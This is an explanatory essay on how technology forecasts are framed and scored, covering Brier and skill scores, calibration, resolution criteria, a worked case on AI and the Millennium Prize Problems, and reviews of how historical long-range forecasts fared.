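# What dated technology predictions are worth compared with trends, conditional forecasts and claims about mechanisms

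## Four kinds of claim about future technology and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines, materials and methods people will have, when they will have them and how well those technologies will work. Informal prediction is old, but organised forecasting dates from the end of the Second World War. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945.

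Forecasts take four main forms. A dated forecast names an event and a calendar year. A trend extrapolation continues a measured quantity along its past curve. A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens. A mechanism claim links a cause to an effect it tends to produce, without giving a date. These forms fail in different ways, so it helps to know which one a forecast takes before asking whether it is true.

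### One expectation in four forms

The expectation that solar power will become cheap could be written as a dated forecast: "By the end of 2020, electricity from large US solar plants will cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour or less." The US government had made this figure the 2020 target of a programme called SunShot, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) reported that the industry had already reached it. (A target is not a forecast, since the department was working to bring the result about, but the same sentence can serve as either.) The forecaster commits to an event, a deadline and a rule for measuring the result. If the deadline passes without the event, the forecast has failed, even if the event happens later. According to Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot's $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*, the department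 left subsidies out of its cost figure and assumed the average climate of Kansas City. A rule that counted subsidies or assumed a sunnier city would give a different cost for the same panels, which could change whether the forecast succeeds.

The trend version is that the cost of solar power has been falling for years and will go on falling at the same rate. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade* puts the past fall at about 28 cents to 6. Anyone who makes this claim commits to a quantity and a curve, and usually assumes, without saying so, that whatever has been driving the curve will continue. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes much less reliable once the driving forces change substantially. Each new measurement tests the claim, so evidence can count against it long before any final date.

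"If subsidies continue, solar power will undercut coal" is a conditional forecast. Its author asserts a link between subsidies and solar's price advantage but doesn't predict what legislators will do. The forecast is wrong only if subsidies continue and solar fails to undercut coal. If the subsidies end, it remains untested, whatever happens to the price.

The last kind is a claim about a mechanism, such as "Costs tend to fall as production accumulates, because manufacturers get better at what they make in quantity." It does not predict how many panels anyone will make. The evidence against it would be industries where output accumulated and costs did not fall. A single exception would weaken the claim without refuting it, because "tend to" leaves room for another cause, such as a shortage of a raw material. The claim is therefore hard to refute, but on its own it doesn't give anyone a year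 to plan for.

The philosopher Karl Popper explained how some of these forms are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science mostly yields conditional predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will". An astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse without the "if" by adding the fact that the conditions hold. Similarly, a predicted date for cheap solar power assumes that costs fall with production, that something keeps production growing, and that both happen at a certain rate. The date can be wrong if any of these assumptions is. Popper thought a trend could not replace a law in such a prediction, because a trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change.

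Popper went further and held that nobody can make unconditional predictions about human history. He argued that such predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system, and that no society can know now what it will discover later. The argument about discovery applies directly to technology. But Popper was arguing against predictions like those of eclipses, and a forecaster who says "70%" is claiming much less. Meteorologists give probabilities for the weather, which does not repeat itself like the planets either, and many of the tools for judging forecasts come from their work.

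*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies predictions about AI differently, as timelines, scenarios, plans and general issues, and treats trend extrapolation as a method of reaching a prediction. It counts a statement as a prediction only if believing it changes what a person expects to see, and this test applies to every form above.

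### When a forecast carries information

A forecast is informative when it moves a reasonable reader's expectations away from the baseline and towards the truth. The baseline is a simple forecast that takes no special insight, such as that nothing will change, that the trend will continue, or that the event will happen as often as similar events have happened before (its base rate). *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but doesn't change what anyone expects.

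How well a forecast scores can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Almost any forecast of cheaper solar power would have looked good against a baseline of "no change". For a quantity that has been moving steadily, the continued trend is a fairer baseline.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an episode from 1884 that shows how badly a score can mislead without a baseline. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

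Finley's warnings were still useful to people living in those districts. Tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 warnings (28%) and only 23 of the 2,703 all-clears (less than 1%), compared with a base rate of 1.8%. Finley's mistake was partly to predict a flat "tornado" when the record supported a probability of roughly one in four. Giving credit for that kind of knowledge requires a score that works on probabilities.

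### The Brier, logarithmic and skill scores

The most common such score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is (p − o)² averaged over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The original version, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. Scores on that scale need to be halved before they are compared with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

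The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, but most recent work makes lower better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The table below uses natural logarithms with the sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

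| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% does somewhat worse on the Brier score than one who gave it 90%, and twice as badly on the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gave it 100% receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. The difference between the scores matters for unlikely events. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are close (0.98 and 0.998), while their logarithmic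 scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected result only by stating exactly what they believe. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. The average gap between p and o, without the square, is not strictly proper, because someone who believed 60% would get the best expected score by stating 100%.

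Neither score includes a baseline. The skill score adds one:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one no better than the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Brier worked through ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. On the 0-to-1 scale the forecaster scored 0.095, and stating 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill was 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. The forecaster therefore had a little under half the error of the base rate. Nobody knew beforehand that the rate would be 30%, but a baseline of 20%, taken from past climate records, would have scored 0.22.

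By the same arithmetic, Finley's tornado forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034 when treated as certainties, against 0.018 for the base rate, a skill of about −0.9. Restated as "28%" for each warning and "0.9%" for each all-clear, they score 0.015, and the skill rises to about +0.14. The two versions use the same maps and judgements and differ only in their stated confidence. The second score is generous, because those percentages come from the results themselves.

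*Forecast verification* cautions that skill scores are unstable in small samples, especially for rare events. A technology forecaster may have only a dozen resolved questions, while Finley had thousands. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally not proper, so forecasters can slightly improve their scores by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe, though for the Brier skill score this gain shrinks as forecasts accumulate. They also advise care in comparing scores from different sets of questions, because one set may be easier.

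### Calibration and the forecaster who always states the base rate

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. Brier checked it on a series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster gave rain a chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. When the forecaster gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but overstated the chance of rain, which is fairly easy to correct once someone has kept a record of forecasts and outcomes.

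Good calibration is compatible with knowing almost nothing about the case at hand. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration. The Brier score splits into parts that make the gap visible, as Allan Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution measures how far the forecaster sorts events into groups that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. The constant forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so only uncertainty remains: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the baseline figure in Brier's example.

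Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, used a simulation to show the same thing for forecasts of a quantity. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a "current state" and then an outcome scattered around it. One forecaster knew the current state and gave the spread of outcomes around it. Another ignored it and always gave the long-run spread of outcomes, which has twice the variance. A standard check of calibration did not distinguish the two forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing the sharpest, meaning the most concentrated, of the calibrated forecasts.

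In technology, the constant forecaster might be an analyst who knows that one in ten laboratory battery designs reaches the market within a decade (an invented figure) and gives every new design a 10% chance. This forecast doesn't help an investor choose between two designs, but it is quite useful to one who was about to believe an inventor's claim of 90%. The base rate is often a good first estimate that needs adjusting for the particular design.

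### Whether, when and how much

A dated prediction combines questions that a reader may need to keep apart. The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting lists invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion as separate things to predict. For most purposes, these can be reduced to whether something will happen, when, and how large its effects will be.

The probability that something happens by a given year is the probability that it ever happens, multiplied by the probability that it happens by that year if it ever does. Suppose two people each give a new kind of reactor a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. The first thinks the design has a 50% chance of ever working and, if it does, an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. The second is certain that it will work but gives it a 40% chance of arriving by then. Their forecasts for 2040 will get the same score under any scoring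 rule, whatever happens. But if 2040 passes without a reactor, the first person should lower the chance of ever seeing one from 50% to about 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6), while the second should remain certain that one will come. Someone deciding whether to keep funding the work therefore needs to know the two probabilities separately.

An event can happen ahead of schedule and still have little effect. Solar power met its 2020 cost target in 2017, but the U.S. Department of Energy put solar's share of US electricity demand that year at "more than 1%".

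Errors in the other direction can do more harm. Early forecasters of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet "missed the market", in the words of the National Research Council, because they did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, the tendency of some products to become more valuable as more people use them. Xerox had built a working computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, so its managers could have predicted perfectly whether and when the technology would exist. But they did not see that such machines, together with the spread of personal computing, could transform the company's own document business.

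## Checking what would make a dated forecast true or false

To compute a Brier score, a forecaster must first decide whether the event happened. A meteorologist can usually tell by the next morning whether it rained. With technology, two honest people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether a prediction came true, so forecasters need to write down beforehand what will count, which they call the resolution criteria.

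A reader checking a dated claim should look for an event, a deadline, a probability, a judge and a rule for judging. The event should be something an outsider could observe. The deadline should be a specific day, because "by 2030" can mean the start of that year or the end of it. Without a probability, a reader can't tell a firm belief from a guess. The judge is the person or institution that decides whether the event happened, and the rule specifies which data to use, what threshold to apply and what to do if the data never appear.

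The next step is to ask how the claim could be right in substance but false as worded. Solar power that cost 6 cents in Arizona but more in Kansas City would have missed the SunShot target. Conversely, a company that sold one driverless taxi ride a day would make "robotaxis will be in service" true with almost no effect on how people travel.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, describes checking what would make a forecast true or false in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One question was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles rated "SAE Level 4" would provide in 2027 and 2030. Before thinking about the cars, Mayland checked whether SAE had a history of changing its definitions. He also asked whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish figures as openly as Waymo,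 the company behind the baseline estimate. He looks for such "almost legalistic" details because they can decide the result.

### Why old long-range forecasts teach little

Older forecasts rarely pass these checks. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had scored the accuracy of large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found only a few and commissioned another. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much of value from any of this material.

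Vague wording is the most common obstacle. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be operating between 1971 and 1991. Depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions, the growth of the internet makes that true in different decades. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 has no such problem. (Loose wording also feeds the disputes over how many of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions came true.)

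Precise forecasts can also be uncheckable. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their predictions can't be given a Brier score, which depends on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose half of someone's predictions come true. If they gave each one a 50% chance, their average Brier score is 0.25. If they gave each one 90%, it is 0.41, which is much worse than guessing.

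Muehlhauser's fourth complaint is that the forecasts can seldom be compared with a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people taken at the time. He adds that few of the old exercises included a plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Few studies could show which methods had helped, and the questions often differed from those a grantmaker like his employer faces.

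This means that a handful of famous hits or misses is poor evidence for or against long-range forecasting. It doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails.

Some forecasts are hard to make precise, though. Muehlhauser admits that most of his colleagues' forecasts about grants were imprecise, because the factors that mattered most were nearly impossible, or far too expensive, to define precisely. His review for Open Philanthropy describes a fallback, which is writing down the vague claim, explaining its intention, and naming a person to judge it later. One forecast on the platform Metaculus asked whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and three named physicists would vote if the two disagreed. Almost any claim can be scored this way, but the forecaster is then partly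 predicting how the judges will rule.

### A worked case: AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked their panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel, known as LEAP, every month. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered that wave's survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

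They gave probabilities for three deadlines, 31 December of 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Mayland, who also co-wrote the study, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The question resolves to "yes" if there are "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If it is unclear how much the AI helped, five mathematicians from the relevant field vote on whether its part was new and important, and whether people would probably have failed to produce it on their own. Unless CMI issues such a report, the answer is "no", even if the problem has been solved and CMI is just slow to judge the solution.

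Mayland read the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). Under these rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. The institute judges acceptance by evidence such as independent publications, conferences and awards. It then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, and it decides on a prize only after the committee reports.

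Mayland concluded from the two-year wait that a "yes" by the end of 2027 would need a solution before the end of 2025 and an immediate verdict from the institute. He told FRI that he could therefore put his probability "almost to zero". His higher figures for 2030 and 2040 rested mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away.

### What happened in 2026

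The first solution came a year after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

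The official Navier-Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any one of them counts as solving it. OpenAI's proof establishes versions C and D, using a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". A claim can therefore be formally true while people dispute whether it is true in substance.

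The next solution leaves less room for that objection. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had developed the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof the next day. Its table of the seven problems lists the hypothesis's mathematical status as "solved" and its CMI status as "active".

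In the ordinary sense of the words, AI had substantially helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem more than a year before the first deadline. Under the prize rules, the 2027 answer is still "no". Even if a qualifying outlet had published OpenAI's proof on the day of its release, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. The Clay Mathematics Institute can change or reinterpret its rules, but its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), which called the problem "apparently" settled, described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried".

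The answer for 2030 is still open. A qualifying outlet would need to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the institute would have to examine it and report in the time left. In the only precedent, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. A similar gap of seven years would delay a prize for the Navier–Stokes proof until 2033. OpenAI has also said that it does not intend to claim the prize, so it may have little reason to publish in a journal. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of code and no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A 2040 deadline should leave time for nearly any delay.

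However, Mayland's reading is stricter than the wording of the question, which mentions only credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) that a solution has been found, not the prize or the two years. On 4 December 2026, CMI's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described as historic the announcement that "a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had been found and formally verified". Someone could argue that this update is such a report and that the 2027 question should resolve to "yes" now.

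The argument against is that the institute was describing Alpöge's announcement rather than giving its own verdict, and that it then said the "required state of rigorous human understanding" was still to come. The study names both CMI and FRI as the resolution body, so FRI will probably have to choose. A ruling of "No" seems more likely for 2027, because Mayland helped write the study and FRI published his strict reading without correcting it. Still, it is odd that such a carefully written question leaves this open.

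### The scores under each reading

The table gives Brier scores. In the plain meaning, the answer for every deadline is already "yes".

| Deadline | Forecaster | Probability | Score in the plain meaning | Score under the prize rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| End of 2030 | Mayland | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 if yes, 0.16 if no |
| End of 2030 | Median expert | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.63 if yes, 0.04 if no |
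| End of 2030 | Median superforecaster | 20.5% | 0.63 | 0.63 if yes, 0.04 if no |
| End of 2040 | Mayland | 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 if yes, 0.64 if no |
| End of 2040 | Median expert | 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 if yes, 0.36 if no |

Mayland's 2% forecast is almost perfect under the prize rules but almost as bad as a forecast can be in the plain meaning. Its logarithmic score is 0.02 under the prize rules and 3.9 in the plain meaning. His average Brier score over the three dates is 0.45 in the plain meaning, far worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time. If the institute confirms a solution between 2031 and 2040, his average under the prize rules will be 0.07.

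The ranking for 2030 can also reverse. Mayland beats both medians under the plain meaning, but loses to them if the institute has not reported by the deadline. The medians would then score well even though AI had solved the problems four years earlier.

Mayland was forecasting the official answer, and he explained why the two-year rule drove his 2027 number. A reader who sees "2% by 2027" without that explanation could mistake it for an estimate of what AI can do.

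The panel's 20% is harder to interpret, because it combines doubts about AI with doubts about the institute. One panellist might give AI a 90% chance of producing a proof by the end of 2028, and the institute a 22% chance of confirming it by 2030 if it does. Another might give 25% and 80% for the same two events. Both would enter about 20%, but once a proof exists, the first should move to 22% and the second to 80%. Mayland suspected that the fine print was lowering other people's forecasts. Two separate questions, on when a checked proof would exist and when the institute would recognise it, would have shown whether he was right.

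### The same event under a different rule

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is similar but has different conditions. The AI has to work independently, and its proof has to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. It doesn't require a two-year wait or any involvement by the Clay Institute. The median date among its 18 forecasters was August 2035, with a 26.8% chance of success before 2030.

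That is higher than the LEAP medians for the end of 2030, even though "independently" sounds harder than "substantially assist". The lack of a waiting period may be part of the reason. With only 18 forecasters, the difference may also be chance. Either way, the gap between 27% and 20% doesn't show that one group was more optimistic about AI.

The events of 2026 fit the Metaculus wording badly. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different versions to different groups of agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on a related problem. They also used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups, including to the group that found the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. Alpöge also describes guiding the search for the Riemann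 proof, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late on. A strict judge could rule that neither AI worked independently, even after a journal has published both results. The same human help would not count against the forecast under the LEAP wording.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Muehlhauser lists a 1964 prediction that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." He asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The wording also doesn't specify which weather, how far ahead, or whether the prediction would be wrong if reliable forecasts were already in use in 1970. The checklist below uses invented numbers to make the prediction specific enough for a judge to score.

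| Check | Answer for the rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| What is the event? | The US weather service publishes a percentage chance of rain for the next day in 20 named cities, and these forecasts have a skill score of at least 0.3 over a calendar year |
| By which day? | 31 December 1988, and earlier success counts |
| How likely is it? | 70% |
| Who decides? | Three named meteorologists from outside the service, by majority vote, by 30 June 1989 |
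| By what rule? | A day is wet if the main airport's gauge collects at least 0.01 inches, and the baseline is each city's long-run frequency of wet days for that month |
| What if data are missing? | The forecast is void if fewer than 15 cities have complete records |
| How could it be true in substance but fail on paper? | The service could forecast well but say "rain likely" instead of giving a percentage, so the judges convert such phrases using a table fixed in advance |
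| How could it be true on paper but fail in substance? | One year could be unusually easy to forecast, so the service must reach 0.3 in two consecutive years |

The last two checks changed the forecast. Requiring two good years makes success less likely, so the forecaster should reconsider the 70% before publishing it. The new version is also much narrower. It covers only rain one day ahead, so a farmer planning next week's harvest would need a separate forecast with its own threshold.

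## How dated technology forecasts have turned out since 1890

Several researchers have scored large collections of old technology forecasts, despite the forecasts' vague wording. The oldest collection consists of American predictions from 1890 to 1940, which Wise (1976) compared with later events in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. This test is lenient, because a prediction can be "in the process" for decades.

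Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself, as when forecasters foresaw the personal computer but missed its market.

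### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reviewed the list. According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry independently rated each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 meaning "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of them met that standard.

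This rule can fail a forecast that most judges think came true and pass one that only half of them do. Seven "Okays" and one "Not Yet" average 2.125, which fails, while four "Bingos" and four "Not Yets" average exactly 2, which passes.

The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He thinks this is because computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could see where it was heading.

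Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive. He points to their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or chances of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have given the items on the main list chances above 83%. If they had given every item on it 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

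Without a baseline from 1967, it is unclear whether 45% is a good hit rate for such a list.

### Scoring the year as well as the event

Kahn and Wiener gave all their innovations the same deadline, but Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied forecasts for specific years. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came no earlier or later than the predicted year by more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

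Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Accuracy fell more than these figures show, because the rule lets a 30-year forecast miss by nine years either way, but a three-year forecast by only about one.

Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Part of this difference may come from what each method is used to forecast. A forecaster can only extend a curve for something people already measure, but can ask an expert about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

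Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more in the research that Muehlhauser commissioned. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) used 769 forecasts from 16 documents, such as United Nations projections and NASA studies. The forecasts covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Her team judged 761 specific enough to assess and managed to verify 435. The table gives success rates for the main methods, recalculated from her counts.

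| Method | Successes | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| All, including two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each | 152 | 435 | 35% |

(Some percentages that Mullins prints for individual documents don't match her counts. The climate panel IPCC has 4 successes out of 15, which is 27% and not 6.7%. A 1964 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has 11 out of 61, which is 18% and not 16.4%.)

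Trends have the highest success rate in the table, but this is weak evidence that they are the best method. The 80 quantitative forecasts come from only three documents, and success rates differ more between those documents than between methods. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were right (68%), compared with 17 of 40 (43%) in a UN study of urban and rural populations and 2 of 10 in a UN report on agriculture. Without the NASA document, the success rate for quantitative trends is 38%, the same as for models.

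Mullins tested whether the differences could be due to chance. Quantitative trends did significantly better than scenarios and expert judgement, but not significantly better than models. However, these tests treat every forecast as independent, and forecasts in the same document usually share assumptions. For example, a single correct assumption about the pace of progress in electronics would have made many of NASA's forecasts correct.

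### Comparing the forecasts with a guess

Mullins reports that every method did better than an uninformed guess. Her figures don't support this.

Mullins's imaginary guesser picks a year for an event that is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast of t years, the 30% rule allows a window of 1 + 0.6t years, so the chance of a lucky hit is (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59. That is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year one. Mullins averages this chance over lengths from 1 to 36 years and gets 21%. But her study contains no forecasts shorter than ten years, and the average from 10 to 36 years is 25%. The scenarios, at 30%, were only a little better than that, and the experts did worse than either figure.

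Her statistical test assumes that a method is at least as good as guessing and checks whether the results contradict that assumption. The experts' results were not bad enough to contradict it, but that does not show that they beat guessing. In an appendix table, the experts do significantly worse than guessing, with 9 successes out of 61 and a p-value of 0.04. That p-value fits a guess rate of 25%, but the table's label gives the rate as 21%, which would produce a p-value of 0.15. With the 10 successes in the main text and a guess rate of 25%, the p-value is about 0.08, so the experts' poor results could be due to bad luck.

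By the same formula, the ten-year forecasts in Mullins's data succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would have, while the longest forecasts did only slightly better than guesses. Guesses would succeed much more often on the longest forecasts because the window is so wide. Mullins concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another, but she is comparing raw success rates, which were nearly flat at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones.

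The comparison is unfair to the forecasters in one respect, because the guesser's events always happen within the 59 years, while many of the events that real forecasters predicted have never happened.

### Sixty expert forecasts from one report

Mullins's 16% figure for expert judgement is probably the least reliable number in her study as a measure of how well experts forecast, because her counts imply that 60 of the 61 forecasts came from a single source, Gordon and Helmer (1964), *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. This was the first published study to use RAND's Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

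Sackman, who was at RAND himself, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Kott and Perconti describe another Delphi panel, which in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. That is far higher than the 16%, but the figures aren't comparable because the panel only had to say whether each development would happen. Still, the result shows that a single report is weak evidence about a method.

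Some of the RAND failures are also strange. One forecast was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers recorded an error of 42 years. The RAND experts surely knew about the bazooka, so they must have meant something else. The researchers suspected this too, but had no way to find out what the experts had meant.

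Mullins's data are also evidence against the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. After she removed 12 extreme cases, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 quantitative ones (67%). However, nearly all the expert forecasts were RAND's, and the earlier finding may still hold for other experts or for shorter-range forecasts.

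Mullins excluded causal forecasts of the form "Because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable, so her results don't show how well people understand mechanisms. She also counted any probability of 60% or more as "will happen" and any of 40% or less as "will not". A forecaster who gave a 65% chance to something that didn't happen was therefore scored the same as one who was certain it would.

### Military technology in 2020

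Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that predicted the military technology of 2020, and chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. From these they extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, allowing partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

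A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had tested and qualified such a system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. That is a reasonable test of whether a technology exists, and it doesn't require forecasters to predict wars or budgets. But it is much easier to pass than the 30% rule, because it didn't penalize predicting something too late and could count a working system even if no army had bought it in quantity.

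Kott and Perconti made the forecasts harder to fulfil by deleting caveats. For example, they changed "It is possible, if sufficient progress is made" to a flat statement that the technology would be available. But they also left out statements that were too vague to assess, which may have removed some weak forecasts.

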